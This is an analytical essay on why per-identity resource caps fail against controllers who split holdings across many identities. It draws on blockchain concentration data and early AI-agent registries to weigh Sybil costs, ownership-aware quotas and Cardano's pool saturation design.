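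Additivity also means that influence grows in proportion to wealth, and nothing in the rule stops one controller from holding 40 percent. A cap is meant to prevent this, but capping each identity breaks additivity, so a controller can gain influence by splitting its holdings. Suppose no agent may hold more than 1 percent of some resource. A controller with 34 percent can divide it equally among 34 agents. Each agent obeys the cap, but together they hold more than the one third needed to block decisions in a quorum system. Lowering the cap to 0.1 percent would force the controller to use 340 agents, but the 306 extra identities would cost almost nothing if each is a line in a database.

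Softer limits have the same weakness. Under some voting schemes, a participant's weight is the square root of its holding, so 100 tokens carry a weight of 10. If the owner spreads them over 100 identities, they carry a weight of 100. Any rule that gives a large holding less weight than the sum of its parts encourages splitting, while a rule that gives it more weight encourages merging. Operators on the Cardano blockchain, for example, split their pools in response to a limit on each pool's rewards.

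*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a cap of this kind for agents that vote on what enters a shared knowledge base. Each agent is identified by an API key, a string of characters that a program uses to log in. An agent's voting weight has a maximum, which "prevents any single agent from dominating outcomes", and a minimum above zero, so someone with a hundred keys could have a hundred weights. Johnson slows this down by requiring newcomers to build up a record before they can review anything, and leaves a full analysis of attacks to later work.

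### Equal treatment of agents with unequal owners

A controller who wants to get around a cap on holdings still has to acquire the 34 percent. The problem is worse when a system gives resources to every agent, because each extra identity then brings more of them. By Fernandez's theorem, a controller with *m* of *N* agents gets *m*/*N* of the total. This holds for every allocation rule that serves all agents equally and is ownership-blind, meaning it uses no record of who controls which agent.

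In a market with 100 other agents, a newcomer needs 51 identities to take more than a third of the capacity and 101 to take a majority. Its share approaches 100 percent as it adds more. Letting agents take turns doesn't help, because although this is as fair as possible between agents, it treats 50 agents with one owner the same as 50 agents with 50 owners. Fernandez concludes that no rule that ignores ownership can guarantee controllers equal shares when some have many more agents than others.

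A quota per controller avoids this, because a controller's hundredth agent draws on the same quota as its first. Another method gives each agent a weight of 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of agents with the same owner, so ten such agents count for a tenth each. Both methods need a record of ownership. They also complicate enforcement, because the system can no longer check only an agent's own record and must also know what the owner's other agents have used.

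Limits per controller move Douceur's problem from agents to controllers. Someone who can register as ten controllers gets ten quotas, so the limit is only as reliable as the legal identities or other credentials used to register. Equal quotas also give a firm with a million customers the same allowance as a hobbyist. A regulator who made exceptions for large firms would have to decide how much concentration to allow.

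### The missing Sybil cost

A system might be able to do without a register of controllers if one controller had to pay more to run several nodes than several controllers would pay to run one each. Kwon and colleagues call this extra amount the Sybil cost. An ordinary registration fee does not create one. If each identity costs $10, one controller pays $1,000 for a hundred identities, and a hundred controllers with one identity each also pay $1,000 in total. To charge the single controller more, the system would have to detect that all hundred identities belong together, which is the original problem. In 2019 the researchers knew of no open blockchain that had solved this without a trusted authority.

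They then asked how evenly power could spread without a Sybil cost. They call a system (*m*, *ε*, *δ*)-decentralized if it meets two conditions:

- At least *m* controllers run nodes.
- The most powerful controller has at most 1 + *ε* times the power of the controller at the *δ*-th percentile.

A controller's power here is the total power of all the nodes it runs, including power others have delegated to it. In a (1000, 0.5, 10)-decentralized system, for example, at least 1,000 controllers run nodes, and the largest has at most 1.5 times the power of the controller at the tenth percentile. If *ε* and *δ* are zero, all controllers have equal power.

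With a Sybil cost, a system can reach this state from any starting point. One way is to make rewards proportional to the square root of power. A controller with 100 times the power of another then earns only 10 times as much, so the smaller one grows by a larger percentage and the gap closes. The Sybil cost has to be high enough to stop the large controller from splitting its power among several identities to earn more.

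Without a Sybil cost, an owner can defeat the square-root rule by splitting power among many nodes. If the designers respond by cutting everyone's rewards as the number of nodes rises, owners earn more by handing their power to a few operators, which also concentrates it. Kwon and colleagues prove that, if every node is to make a profit, only rewards proportional to power remove the incentives both to split and to combine. But under proportional rewards, large and small holders who reinvest at the same rate grow equally fast on average, so only luck can close the gap between them.

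The main theorem bounds the probability of that much luck. The bound depends on the power of the *δ*-th percentile controller and the most that anyone can gain in one round, each as a fraction of the richest controller's power. It falls towards zero as either fraction does. If the lower controller starts with one ten-thousandth of the richest one's power, and the largest possible gain is a tenth of the richest one's power, the probability that the two become equal is less than about 1 in 100,000, even with unlimited time. Both fractions were smaller in Bitcoin. In the Slush pool, the median user had less than one fifteen-thousandth of the fastest user's computing power, and the user at the 15th percentile had less than one sixty-thousandth. The most that a miner could add by reinvesting one block's reward was less than a thousandth of the fastest user's power.

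A resource cap requires much less than near-equality. A 10 percent cap allows enormous inequality as long as every controller stays below 10 percent, so the theorem does not prove that someone must eventually cross a threshold. Its reasoning does apply to caps, however. As long as nobody knows who controls what, a rule that holds back large holders gives them a reason to split their holdings, and a rule that treats all holdings in proportion to their size preserves existing gaps.

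### Resources that last and resources that expire

Maleki and colleagues examine a different cost, the least an attacker must spend to keep the influence of *s* ordinary participants for *T* periods. They prove that this cost does not have to keep growing with time if four conditions hold: the attacker can divide the resource freely, influence is additive under the voting rule, the resource remains usable from one period to the next, and the attacker can move it between identities. The attacker can then buy the resource once and keep it. The only other cost is coordination, which they assume grows more slowly than *s* × *T*.

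Suppose one participant's influence requires $1,000 worth of the resource. An attacker who wants the influence of 34 participants then pays $34,000, plus the cost of coordination, whether for a week or for two years. If every participant had to spend $1,000 each week, the same influence would cost $3.4 million over a hundred weeks.

Costs rise like this for what the paper calls throughput-bounded resources. Every identity needs its own channel with a maximum rate, nobody can credit one channel's output to another identity, and nothing carries over to the next period. The proof is short, because the definition already requires new spending for every identity in every period. The more useful part of the paper is its classification of real resources:

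| Resource | Lasts from one period to the next | Can move between identities | Cost of keeping influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining hardware | Yes | Yes | Paid once |
| Staked money | Yes | Yes | Paid once |
| Electricity for mining | No | Yes | Grows with time |
| Computation tied to one physical device | No | No | Grows with time and with the number of identities |
| A person taking part in real time | No | No | Grows with time and with the number of identities |

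Most of what AI agents use falls on the wrong side of this division. A controller can save money and move it freely between agents, and the same is true of chips it owns. Rented computing time is more like electricity, because influence that depends on it requires constant payment, but the controller can still shift that time between agents at will. Limits on how many requests an account may send each hour look more promising, since unused requests expire. But Maleki and colleagues point out that users can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts. The limit therefore has to be attached to something that nobody can copy or transfer.

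That leaves physical devices and human attention. A rule could, for example, require a person to approve each large payment by an agent in real time. An agent has neither resource by itself, but both are imperfect limits. Owners can rent out devices or let others operate them remotely, and people can sell their credentials or approve payments for a wage. Software that imitates human responses also lets one channel work faster. Better AI makes this imitation easier, so human participation is an especially doubtful basis for limiting AI agents.

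Even a perfect throughput-bounded resource would only make lasting influence expensive. One controller with 100 channels would pay the same in total as 100 controllers with one channel each, so there would still be no Sybil cost, meaning no extra charge for posing as many controllers. A controller with enough money could buy any share it wanted.

### Agents and owners in practice

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had 1.5 million registered agents by the end of January 2026. *Hacking Moltbook*, a post by the cloud security company Wiz, first reported how many people were behind them. The site's table of owners had about 17,000 entries, or one for every 88 agents. On January 31, Wiz told the site's maintainer that a faulty setting let anyone read and change the entire database. Anyone could also register millions of agents with a simple program, because the site did not limit the rate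 of registration. The site could not check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. Fortune (2026) covered the findings on February 2. In August, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, repeated the figure as around 17,000 human principals.

However, Wiz counted owner accounts, and one person can have several. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) identified 18,651 accounts on X (formerly Twitter) that owned agents. Of these, 5,765 had no followers, which suggests that some people created accounts just for Moltbook. Another 1,247 had names in a pattern typical of automated account creation. There may therefore be far fewer than 17,000 controllers.

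Evidence from the agents' behaviour is less dramatic. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) looked for signs that one operator ran several agents, such as identical posts, activity in the same ten-minute periods, numbered names, and agents that replied to themselves. It found at least one sign for 13.7 percent of the 27,270 agents in its data. *The Moltbook Illusion* placed 31 percent of 22,020 agents in groups of three or more with the same basic name. One of its largest groups had 125 agents called "Gpt", a name that many unrelated owners could have chosen. But both methods would miss a careful controller who gave every agent its own name, style and schedule.

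Another large count comes from ERC-8004, a standard for registering AI agents on blockchains. Each agent gets an identity, which its owner can transfer to someone else, and other users can leave feedback about it. Registration requires no permission and opened on Ethereum on January 29, 2026. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports more than 550,000 identities by October, a figure taken from 8004scan, a website that tracks registrations. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 173,473 identities, counted directly from blockchain records up to May 13, with 32,343 on Ethereum, 90,145 on BNB Smart Chain and 50,985 on Base. Few of them represented working agents. Only 3, 4 and 15 percent, respectively, had a valid registration file with at least one live address for reaching the agent, or roughly 12,000 in total.

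On Ethereum, the top 1 percent of wallets held 58.5 percent of the agents, and a single transaction could register as many as 182. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, examined the first 10,000 agents, which all appeared in less than eight hours. They belonged to 394 wallets, and the ten largest wallets held 51.4 percent of them. By Fernandez's theorem, a system that served those 10,000 agents equally would give each agent only 0.01 percent of its capacity but would give ten wallets more than half.

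Wallets are also an unreliable guide to who controls an agent. On BNB Smart Chain, the top 1 percent of wallets held only 12.1 percent of the agents. Thousands of independent people may have registered them, or a few people may have used thousands of wallets. Conversely, some platforms register agents for their users, so a single wallet may hold agents that many people direct.

The feedback system rejects feedback on an agent from the agent's own owner or operators, but this rule works per identity and appears easy to evade, since an owner can use another wallet. The median cost of a feedback record was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on BNB Smart Chain and Base. Xiong and colleagues flagged 73.5 percent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 percent on Base as members of coordinated groups. Without those reviewers, 15.8, 77.9 and 86.8 percent of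 the rated agents, respectively, would have no feedback left. The method looks for wallets that received their first money from the same source, which suggests common control but does not prove it.

Zhang and colleagues designed AgentValve to limit the damage from such attacks without working out who controls whom. The system sets a limit on how much money each participant trusts particular others with. A buyer's limit for a provider rises after a payment that the buyer rates positively, and a new payment goes through only if chains of trust from the buyer to the provider have enough unused trust to cover it. Suppose only two honest agents trust anyone in an attacker's group, for $10 each. Honest agents can then have at most $20 at risk at any one time, whether the attacker has four identities or ten thousand, because every payment to the group uses up part of those two limits. In the vouching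 schemes that Douceur studied, by contrast, a few corrupt members could admit any number of others. AgentValve still needs some participants known to be honest to start the network. Its limit also applies only to losses at any one time. If buyers don't report a fraud before a deadline, the trust becomes available again and the attacker can repeat the fraud. The system limits what honest agents can lose in payments, but not how much money or compute the attacker can accumulate.

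## How mining power and stake have concentrated

The third premise of the argument for resource caps is that every controller's holdings stay below the threshold over time. Public blockchains are a good test of this because anyone can join them and their records are open. On Bitcoin, Ethereum and Solana, small groups of operators now hold enough mining power or stake to break a guarantee if they acted together. The size of these groups depends on whether one counts validators, the firms behind them, or whoever decides where the money goes.

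### Three measures of concentration

The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of controllers whose combined share exceeds a given threshold. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (Ju, Valavi and colleagues, 2025) traces the measure to a 2017 proposal by Balaji Srinivasan and Leland Lee, with a threshold of 51 percent. *Decentralization in PoS Blockchain Consensus* (Motepalli and Jacobsen, 2025) instead uses thresholds of one third and two thirds, because controllers with one third of the votes can stall a quorum system by withholding them, and controllers with two thirds can decide its outcomes.

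The coefficient does not depend on how the remaining shares are distributed. It is also calculated as if the members of the group were independent, so it comes out too high if two of them have the same owner or already work together. Researchers can seldom see who controls the shares, so they count accounts or brand names instead.

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, is the average difference between all pairs of participants' holdings, divided by twice the average holding. Equal holdings score 0, and scores near 1 mean that a few participants hold almost everything. A network with a single validator therefore scores 0, even though that validator holds everything. Ju and colleagues compare two less extreme networks that both score 0.15. One has two validators holding 65 and 35 percent, and the other has four holding 30, 30, 30 and 10 percent. Only the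 first has a validator with a majority. Aliyu and colleagues add that a Gini coefficient of token holdings is weak evidence about consensus when holdings do not determine influence.

AgentCity's fairness score is based on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of squared shares. Squaring gives the largest holder most of the weight, so the index can miss a group of mid-sized holders who are dangerous together. Suppose one network has a holder with 30 percent and 700 others with 0.1 percent each, while another has eleven equal holders. Both have an index of about 0.09, but it takes 35 holders to exceed one third of the first network and only four in the second.

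For a threshold guarantee, the Nakamoto coefficient is the most useful of the three, provided that the count is of the right thing.

### Three stakers, eight, or 386,000

Yang, Yaish and colleagues (2026), in *Your Loss is My Gain*, list Ethereum's fifty largest stakers as of February 2026. The largest is Lido, a service that pools deposits from many owners. These are the top nine, with running totals that include Lido and leave it out:

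| Staker | Share of stake | Running total | Running total without Lido |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lido | 23.40% | 23.40% | – |
| Binance | 9.19% | 32.59% | 9.19% |
| ether.fi | 6.45% | 39.03% | 15.64% |
| Coinbase | 4.84% | 43.87% | 20.47% |
| Figment | 3.97% | 47.84% | 24.44% |
| Kraken | 3.78% | 51.62% | 28.22% |
| Blockdaemon | 2.67% | 54.28% | 30.89% |
| Everstake | 1.87% | 56.15% | 32.75% |
| Kiln | 1.68% | 57.83% | 34.43% |

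Lido and Binance together hold just under one third of the stake, so the Nakamoto coefficient is three. If either had taken over Liquid Collective, which has 0.76 percent, the coefficient would have been two.

Lido passes its deposits to dozens of node operators, who run the validators and hold the keys that sign votes. If each operator runs less than 2 percent of Ethereum's stake, and none is also one of the other firms in the table, the coefficient rises to eight. This is because the six largest stakers other than Lido hold 30.89 percent (last column), and any two more operators of ordinary size take them past one third.

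The assumption about overlap is doubtful because firms such as Figment, Blockdaemon and Everstake have run validators both for Lido and under their own names. If each of these three ran another 0.65 percent for Lido, seven operators would be enough. But ether.fi is also a pool, and splitting it up too would raise the number again.

The number of validators has almost no bearing on security, because one firm can run tens of thousands of them. A third of the stake equals about 386,000 validators of 32 ETH each (the most that counted for one validator until 2025), so counting validators makes control of the stake look far more dispersed than it is.

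Whether to count Lido as one entity or several depends on the danger being assessed. An attack that requires contradictory votes needs the cooperation of the operators, who hold the keys, so Lido's operators count separately. A serious flaw in Lido's own software could affect all its deposits at once, so in that case Lido counts as one. Anyone measuring the shares of AI agents that have different owners but run on one company's service would face the same choice.

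The Ethereum table also shows that a general measure of concentration can be misleading. Its Herfindahl–Hirschman index is about 0.075, and Lido accounts for nearly three quarters of that. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market as highly concentrated only above 0.18. A regulator using this standard would see little cause for concern, even though three stakers could prevent the network from finalizing blocks.

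### Shares in 2026

Recent figures for Bitcoin are less exact. Basis Desk's *Mining Pool Centralization* (2026), an AI-generated explainer from November 26, reports that a few pools, including Foundry USA, AntPool and F2Pool, often coordinate more than half of the network's computing power. For Ethereum, a newer list that Jiang and colleagues published in August puts Lido at 22.3 percent, Binance at 8.3 percent and ether.fi at 5.2 percent. For Solana, the best source is *Does Delegation Deliver?* (Sokoto, Balduf and colleagues, 2026), a long study of its validators that was published in November but covers the period up to March.

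| Network | Date of figures | Unit counted | Smallest group that passes a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin | November 2026 | Mining pools | A few pools for one half |
| Ethereum | February 2026 | Stakers, with each pool as one | 3 for one third, 6 for one half, 18 for two thirds |
| Ethereum | August 2026 | Stakers, with each pool as one | 3 for one third, 7 for one half |
| Solana | December 2024 to March 2026 | Validators | About 20 for one third, about 80 for two thirds |
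| Solana | December 2024 to March 2026 | Accounts that direct delegated stake | 10 to 17 for one third, 80 to 135 for two thirds |

The rows cannot be used to rank the networks because a pool on Bitcoin, a staking service on Ethereum and a validator on Solana are different kinds of unit. Solana would look more concentrated if stake were counted by firm. Jiang and colleagues reproduce a list from 2025 in which no Solana validator has more than 3.3 percent of the stake, but two of the top ten are called "Figment" and "Ledger by Figment", with 2.57 and 2.44 percent. If one firm runs both, it is the largest operator on the list. Four names (Binance, Coinbase, Figment and Everstake) appear in the top ten of both Ethereum and Solana, so a failure at one firm could affect two networks that seem independent.

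Shares have both risen and fallen. Lido alone held nearly one third of Ethereum's stake in 2022 and 2023, and its token holders voted against limiting its size. Its share then fell by about ten percentage points without a cap. This is encouraging, but the stake did not return to people running their own validators. Yang and colleagues find that pools and liquid staking services have held about half of Ethereum's stake since the network adopted proof of stake in September 2022. In their February table, exchanges held another 23 percent.

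Ju and colleagues tracked daily block production with a fourth measure, Shannon entropy, which rises when more participants share the work and when they share it more evenly. Four equal participants score 2 and eight score 3. By this measure, Ethereum and Solana had become less concentrated by 2025, while Bitcoin had become more concentrated since late 2021. However, the calculation counts names under the same controller separately, so production could appear less concentrated if a large operator split its share among several names.

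### Solana's validators and the money behind them

Sokoto and colleagues tested whether delegation works as its designers hoped. On Solana, anyone can run a validator and attract stake from token owners. The validator keeps part of the rewards as a commission and passes the rest to those owners. In principle, owners move their stake to reliable validators, and this competition keeps power spread out.

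The researchers collected records for 232 epochs, periods of about two days each, from December 9, 2024 to March 15, 2026. The records covered the stake, commission, voting performance and location of 2,060 validators, and the account that directed each delegated deposit. The researchers examined how widely power was spread, whether running a validator was profitable, and what made owners choose one validator over another.

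During the study, the number of active validators on Solana fell from 1,397 to 775. The number needed to hold one third of the stake, which is enough to block the network, hardly changed, so the validators that left were mostly small. Motepalli and Jacobsen use a variant of the Nakamoto coefficient that expresses this number as a percentage of all validators, and they interpret a higher percentage as better decentralization. The problem is that the percentage can rise simply because small validators leave. On Solana it rose from 1.4 to 2.6 percent, although about as many validators as before could block the network.

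Stake also became concentrated geographically. Validators in Germany held about 10 percent of the stake at the start and about 30 percent at the end, and on some dates they alone held more than one third. Sokoto and colleagues attribute most of this to validators moving to data centers in Frankfurt, which has one of the world's largest internet exchange points. Faster connections bring higher rewards. A power failure or court order in one country could therefore affect otherwise unrelated validators.

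The number of delegating accounts grew from about 450,000 to 600,000, yet between 10 and 17 of them directed a third of the stake. Many of these large accounts belong to intermediaries that invest other people's money, so the figure measures control of the stake rather than ownership. It may also understate the concentration, because one controller can use multiple accounts. Several of the large accounts held almost exactly 5 million SOL (Solana's currency), which suggests that somebody deliberately divided a larger sum.

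Some of the biggest intermediaries are delegation programs, which are meant to spread power by placing stake with validators that meet certain conditions. These programs directed 17 percent of the total. The Solana Foundation's program supports new and small validators, and another favors regions with few validators. The programs help small validators survive, but they also give their operators much influence over which ones survive. Of the validators that left, 71 percent had once received the foundation's support and became unprofitable after losing it.

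Stake owners responded more to commission and official approval than to reliability. In a statistical model, a typical validator had a 29 percent chance of ending the study with more stake than it began with. The chance was 32 percentage points higher for validators approved by the foundation's program. Validators that cut their commission were 22 points more likely to gain stake over the next 20 epochs. Owners did leave validators that stopped voting, but the effects were less consistent. These are associations, and Sokoto and colleagues do not claim that approval or a lower commission caused the growth.

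Many owners did not monitor their deposits at all. The study found 309 validators that switched their commission between 0 and 100 percent, possibly to attract deposits by charging nothing and then keep all the voting rewards. Two changed it more than 170 times each. If owners overlook losing their own income, they are unlikely to notice voting power slowly drifting towards a threshold.

### Who decides what goes into a block

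Shares of mining power and stake also don't always show who controls the contents of blocks. In a Bitcoin pool, miners use their computing power to search for a solution to the proof-of-work puzzle, but the pool usually prepares the block template, which lists the transactions and specifies the block to build on. If two pools use the same template, one operator makes these choices for both.

Mining pools send block templates to their miners as jobs, and outsiders can connect to several pools and compare the jobs. *Bitcoin Mining Centralization in 2025*, by the pseudonymous developer 0xB10C, reported that several smaller pools appeared to pass on templates from AntPool. If those pools are counted as part of AntPool, six pools mined more than 95 percent of all blocks.

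Shared templates can greatly lower the Nakamoto coefficient. Suppose the two biggest pools have 30 and 15 percent of the computing power, and so need at least one more pool for a majority. If several small pools with a combined 6 percent use the second pool's templates, two operators decide the contents of 51 percent of blocks. Matching templates do not prove common ownership, since a small pool could be buying a service. Miners also keep their machines and can switch them to another pool within minutes, so a pool that openly attacked the network might quickly lose its computing power.

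Ethereum deliberately separates proposing a block from choosing its contents. A validator whose turn it is to propose a block usually sells the right to fill it to a specialized firm called a block builder. Builders compete by finding profitable ways to select and order transactions, for example by trading on price differences between exchanges. Validators could do this themselves, but the most skilled would then earn more and grow faster. Sokoto and colleagues explain that the design accepts concentration among builders to avoid it among validators.

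Ethereum's block builders have concentrated. Sen Yang, Kartik Nayak and Fan Zhang found in *Decentralization of Ethereum's Builder Market* (2025) that two firms produced more than 85 percent of blocks. Their power is limited because builders do not vote on which blocks become final. If the builders of 85 percent of blocks refused to include a transaction, it would wait an average of about seven blocks, or 80 seconds, for another builder to include it. At 99 percent, the average wait would be 20 minutes. The danger of a share depends on what it controls, because 85 percent of the votes would be catastrophic while 85 percent of block building mostly causes delay.

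### Why participants pool, delegate and grow

A Bitcoin miner working alone has a small chance of a large reward. According to EconoTimes' *Independent Bitcoin Miners Find 41 Blocks So Far in 2026* (2026), independent miners had found 41 blocks by November 28, each worth about $187,000. The whole network, at its usual pace, would have produced nearly 48,000 blocks in that time. A miner with enough computing power to find one block a year on average has a 37 percent chance of finding none in a given year. A pool would pay the same miner small, fairly regular amounts for the work contributed.

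Bigger pools give miners smoother payments, up to a point. A pool with 1 percent of the computing power finds no block on about one day in four, while a pool with 10 percent finds about 14 a day. Growing from 10 to 30 percent makes payments only slightly smoother. Smoother income explains why miners join pools, but not why a few pools would hold half the network's computing power. Lin William Cong, Zhiguo He and Jiasun Li argue in *Decentralized Mining in Centralized Pools* (2021) that the pressure to concentrate weakens as pools grow, because large pools charge higher fees and miners can spread their machines over several pools.

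Economies of scale have no such natural limit. On Solana, a validator pays about the same for votes and hardware whatever its stake, while its revenue is proportional to its stake. Sokoto and colleagues estimate that this cost was 2.8 SOL per epoch at the end of their study period. At that cost, a validator that earns 3 SOL keeps 0.2, while one with ten times the stake earns 30 and keeps 27.2, or 136 times as much. Up to 45 percent of validators were losing money at any one time, and 78 percent of those that left were unprofitable at the time. These estimates assume the same cost for every validator, so actual profits may differ. Some departures may also have been sensible, because the price of SOL fell by about 60 percent and a less valuable network can support fewer validators.

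Ethereum's minimum deposit of 32 ETH, worth more than $100,000 when Yang and colleagues wrote, keeps many ether holders from running a validator. Pools combine smaller deposits to meet the minimum. Liquid staking services also give each depositor a token that represents the deposit and its future rewards. The depositor can sell the token or borrow against it while the deposit stays staked. A token that many people already trade is easier to sell and more widely accepted as collateral, which gives new depositors a reason to choose the largest service. Lido's decline shows that this advantage can be overcome.

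These tokens also make a new attack possible. Across six pools, Yang and colleagues found that better staking returns tended to precede a rise in the price of the pool's token relative to ETH. An attacker could therefore bet against a pool's token and then disrupt the pool. In their simulations, an attacker with 20 percent of the stake reduced the number of blocks produced by another pool that also held 20 percent by about 8.3 percent. For three real pools, the bet made a profit more than half the time. The attack does not require a third of the stake or break the voting guarantees.

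Exchanges gain stake because they already hold their customers' coins. Many people leave coins there for trading and can stake them with one click, without choosing a validator or managing a key, and the exchange then controls the votes. The February table lists 18 exchanges among Ethereum's fifty largest stakers, and Binance, Coinbase and Kraken alone hold 17.8 percent. On Solana, exchanges direct about 8 percent of the stake. Few of these customers probably meant to give their exchange a say in consensus.

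### Does compounding make the rich richer?

Staking pays rewards in the same coins that give voting power, so it seems obvious that large holders must pull ahead. Ioanid Roşu and Fahad Saleh showed in *Evolution of Shares in a Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrency* (2021) that under simple conditions they do not. Suppose there are 100 coins and you own ten. Each round, the network creates one coin and gives it to a holder chosen with probability equal to the holder's share. You have a 10 percent chance of owning 11 coins out of 101 and a 90 percent chance of still owning ten. Your expected share is

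0.1 × 11/101 + 0.9 × 10/101 = 10/100,

exactly what you had before. The same calculation works for any share and any reward.

Luck can still change individual shares, though each new coin matters less as the total grows. Because the expected share is constant, a standard result in probability implies that the chance of ever reaching a given level is at most the starting share divided by that level. A holder who starts with 5 percent therefore has at most a 15 percent chance of ever reaching one third. For a holder who starts with 30 percent, the limit is 90 percent, which is too high to be much of a safeguard. The actual chances are much lower in both cases when each reward is a tiny part of the total.

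This agrees with the theorem by Kwon and colleagues that proportional rewards do not close existing gaps. In the model, everyone reinvests all rewards, nobody pays any costs, and no money enters from outside. For gaps to widen, at least one of these conditions has to fail. On Solana, flat costs take a larger percentage from small validators. Owners who spend their rewards also fall behind those who reinvest them.

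Perepelitsa (2026), in *The Financialization of Proof-of-Stake*, drops the assumption about outside money. His model of Ethereum has investors, who divide their wealth between staking and other investments, and consumers, who need to keep some coins for transactions. The staking yield is inversely proportional to the square root of the total stake, so quadrupling the stake halves the yield. As investors' wealth compounds elsewhere, they move part of it into staking, which pushes the yield down. Eventually the yield is close to zero and consumers stop staking, which leaves investors with all the votes.

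The result holds only if investors stake to reduce their risk, which in the model requires the variance of their outside returns to exceed the average return. A fund that returns an average of 7 percent a year would need a standard deviation above 26 percent, which is high for a broad stock fund measured in dollars. But the model measures wealth in ETH, and swings in ETH's price could make the condition easier to meet. If the condition isn't met, the amount that investors stake levels off instead of growing with their wealth. Even in the model's worst case, where investors end up with all the stake, it could be spread across thousands of independent people, and no one would come near a threshold unless they all used the same few services.

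For AI agents, the more troubling assumption is that every coin earns the same return. A blockchain's rules can guarantee this, but in an ordinary market, those who trade or work best earn more. An agent with a lasting advantage could therefore grow past a threshold without pooling, custody or luck.

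## Limits that blockchains have tried

Blockchain communities have watched this concentration for more than a decade, and some have tried to stop it. Several wrote limits into their software, and others asked the largest holders to limit themselves. These attempts are the closest existing tests of a resource cap for AI agents.

### Cardano's saturation point

Cardano, a proof-of-stake blockchain, has the most carefully designed cap. Owners of its currency, ADA, delegate their coins to pools, and every five days the network divides rewards among the pools. A pool's reward stops growing with its size once the pool holds 1/*k* of all coins, where *k* is the number of pools the designers want. Cardano sets *k* at 500, so this saturation point is 0.2 percent, or about 77 million ADA. Owners can still add coins to a saturated pool, but more coins then share the same reward, so owners have a reason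 to move to another pool.

An operator can respond by opening a second pool. Brünjes, Kiayias and colleagues (2018), in *Reward Sharing Schemes for Stake Pools*, foresaw this and added a bonus for the pledge, which is the operator's own money in the pool. Let *R* be the pot, σ the pool's share of all coins, *s* the pledge as a share of all coins, and *a*₀ the weight given to the pledge. Counting σ and *s* only up to 1/*k*, a pool receives

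*R*/(1 + *a*₀) × [σ + *a*₀*ks*(σ − *s*(1 − *k*σ))].

At saturation, σ equals 1/*k* and the formula shrinks to

*R*/(1 + *a*₀) × (1/*k* + *a*₀*s*).

Cardano sets *a*₀ at 0.3. A saturated pool therefore gets 77 percent of the maximum reward if its operator pledges nothing, and the full reward if the operator owns every coin in the pool.

Brünjes and colleagues proved that if participants seek profit and anticipate one another's reactions, the system has a stable state with exactly *k* equal pools. The participants who offer the best combination of a large pledge and low costs run those pools. In *Pool Splitting Behaviour and Equilibrium Properties in Cardano's Rewards Scheme* (2022), researchers at the University of Edinburgh's Blockchain Technology Lab simulated participants who could each run several pools. With 1,000 participants, a target of ten pools and Cardano's real pledge weight of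 0.3, ten different operators ended up with one pool each. With a pledge weight of 0.003, a single operator controlled half the pools and half the stake.

The live network looks more like the second simulation, even though it uses the pledge weight from the first. *Where stake concentrates across the pool population* (Henin, 2026) reports that in April 2026, 83 operators ran 449 of the 731 pools large enough to produce blocks reliably, and held 76.7 percent of the stake in those 731 pools. The theory predicts a stable state in which it would take 251 operators to hold a majority, but 48 operators held 68.7 percent. The top five, which include Coinbase, Figment and Binance, held 25.7 percent. Input Output, the company that develops Cardano, has counted a rise in multi-pool operators from 23 to 85, while the number of single-pool operators fell from 555 to 291 over the same period.

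The pledge bonus has had little effect on these operators. Of the 48 with enough stake to fill at least one pool, 42 pledge less than 2 percent of it. Ten of the 42 are exchanges or institutional services, which cannot pledge their customers' coins, but the other 32 could pledge more. Pledged coins earn the ordinary reward as well as the bonus, as Blockchain Technology Lab explains, so an operator who filled a pool entirely with its own coins would earn about 2.9 percent a year in total. Henin explains the low pledges by comparing the bonus alone, which is at most 0.68 percent a year, with the roughly 2.3 percent that delegating the coins pays. This comparison is misleading because it leaves out the ordinary reward on pledged coins.

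The reward formula offers a better explanation. At saturation the bonus is proportional to the pledge, so an operator who divides a pledge among several saturated pools loses none of it. Suppose an operator owns 7.7 million ADA, pledges it all to one pool, and fills that pool with other people's coins. The pledge raises the pool's reward by 3 percent. If the operator instead fills ten pools and pledges a tenth of the ADA to each, every pool's reward rises by 0.3 percent. The total bonus is the same, but the operator collects fees from ten pools instead of one. The only penalty is that each pool is slightly less attractive to delegators, who would earn about 2.27 percent a year before fees instead of 2.33. That costs someone with 1,000 ADA about 0.6 ADA a year, or 15 cents at the price Henin uses.

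Few delegators would notice if an operator split its pledge, although the theory assumed that they would compare returns and leave. Input Output found that half of all moves between pools made no detectable difference to the delegator's return, and that delegators moved to more expensive pools about as often as to cheaper ones.

A lower saturation point would not solve the problem. Doubling *k* to 1,000 would halve the saturation point, and each large operator would need twice as many pools. In the Edinburgh simulations, changing *k* made little difference when the pledge weight was too low to prevent splitting. A much higher pledge weight would discourage splitting, but it would also give rich operators an advantage that small ones could not match.

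Liesenfelt, Wiley and colleagues, in *Pledge Leverage-Based Staking Rewards*, propose a different rule, which Cardano has not adopted. In addition to the existing cap, a pool would earn rewards on at most *L* times its operator's pledge, with *L* probably set at 100. An operator with 1 million ADA could then earn rewards on at most 100 million. Henin (2026), evaluating the proposal, notes that splitting the pledge among several pools would not change this total. The rule would therefore limit controllers without anyone having to identify them. But the limit rises with the controller's wealth, and at *L* = 100 it is loose. An operator could earn rewards on a third of all staked ADA by pledging about 70 million ADA, worth some $18 million.

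### Ethereum's limit per validator

Until May 2025, 32 ETH was both the minimum that an Ethereum validator could stake and the maximum that counted towards its votes and rewards. The designers wanted validators of equal size, which makes it simpler to assign them to random committees. They did not intend the rule to limit an owner's total voting power, and it did not. An owner with 3.2 million ETH could run 100,000 validators and have the same voting power as if the full amount had counted in a single validator.

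The limit increased the number of messages the network had to handle. Ethereum passed one million active validators in 2024, and each one sends a vote every 6.4 minutes. Most of these messages came from operators who ran thousands of validators and sent the same vote from each. The Pectra upgrade in May 2025 therefore raised the maximum to 2,048 ETH per validator and left the minimum at 32. A holder of 3.2 million ETH now needs only 1,563 validators. If every large operator merged its validators, the number of identities would fall sharply, but everyone's share of the votes would stay the same.

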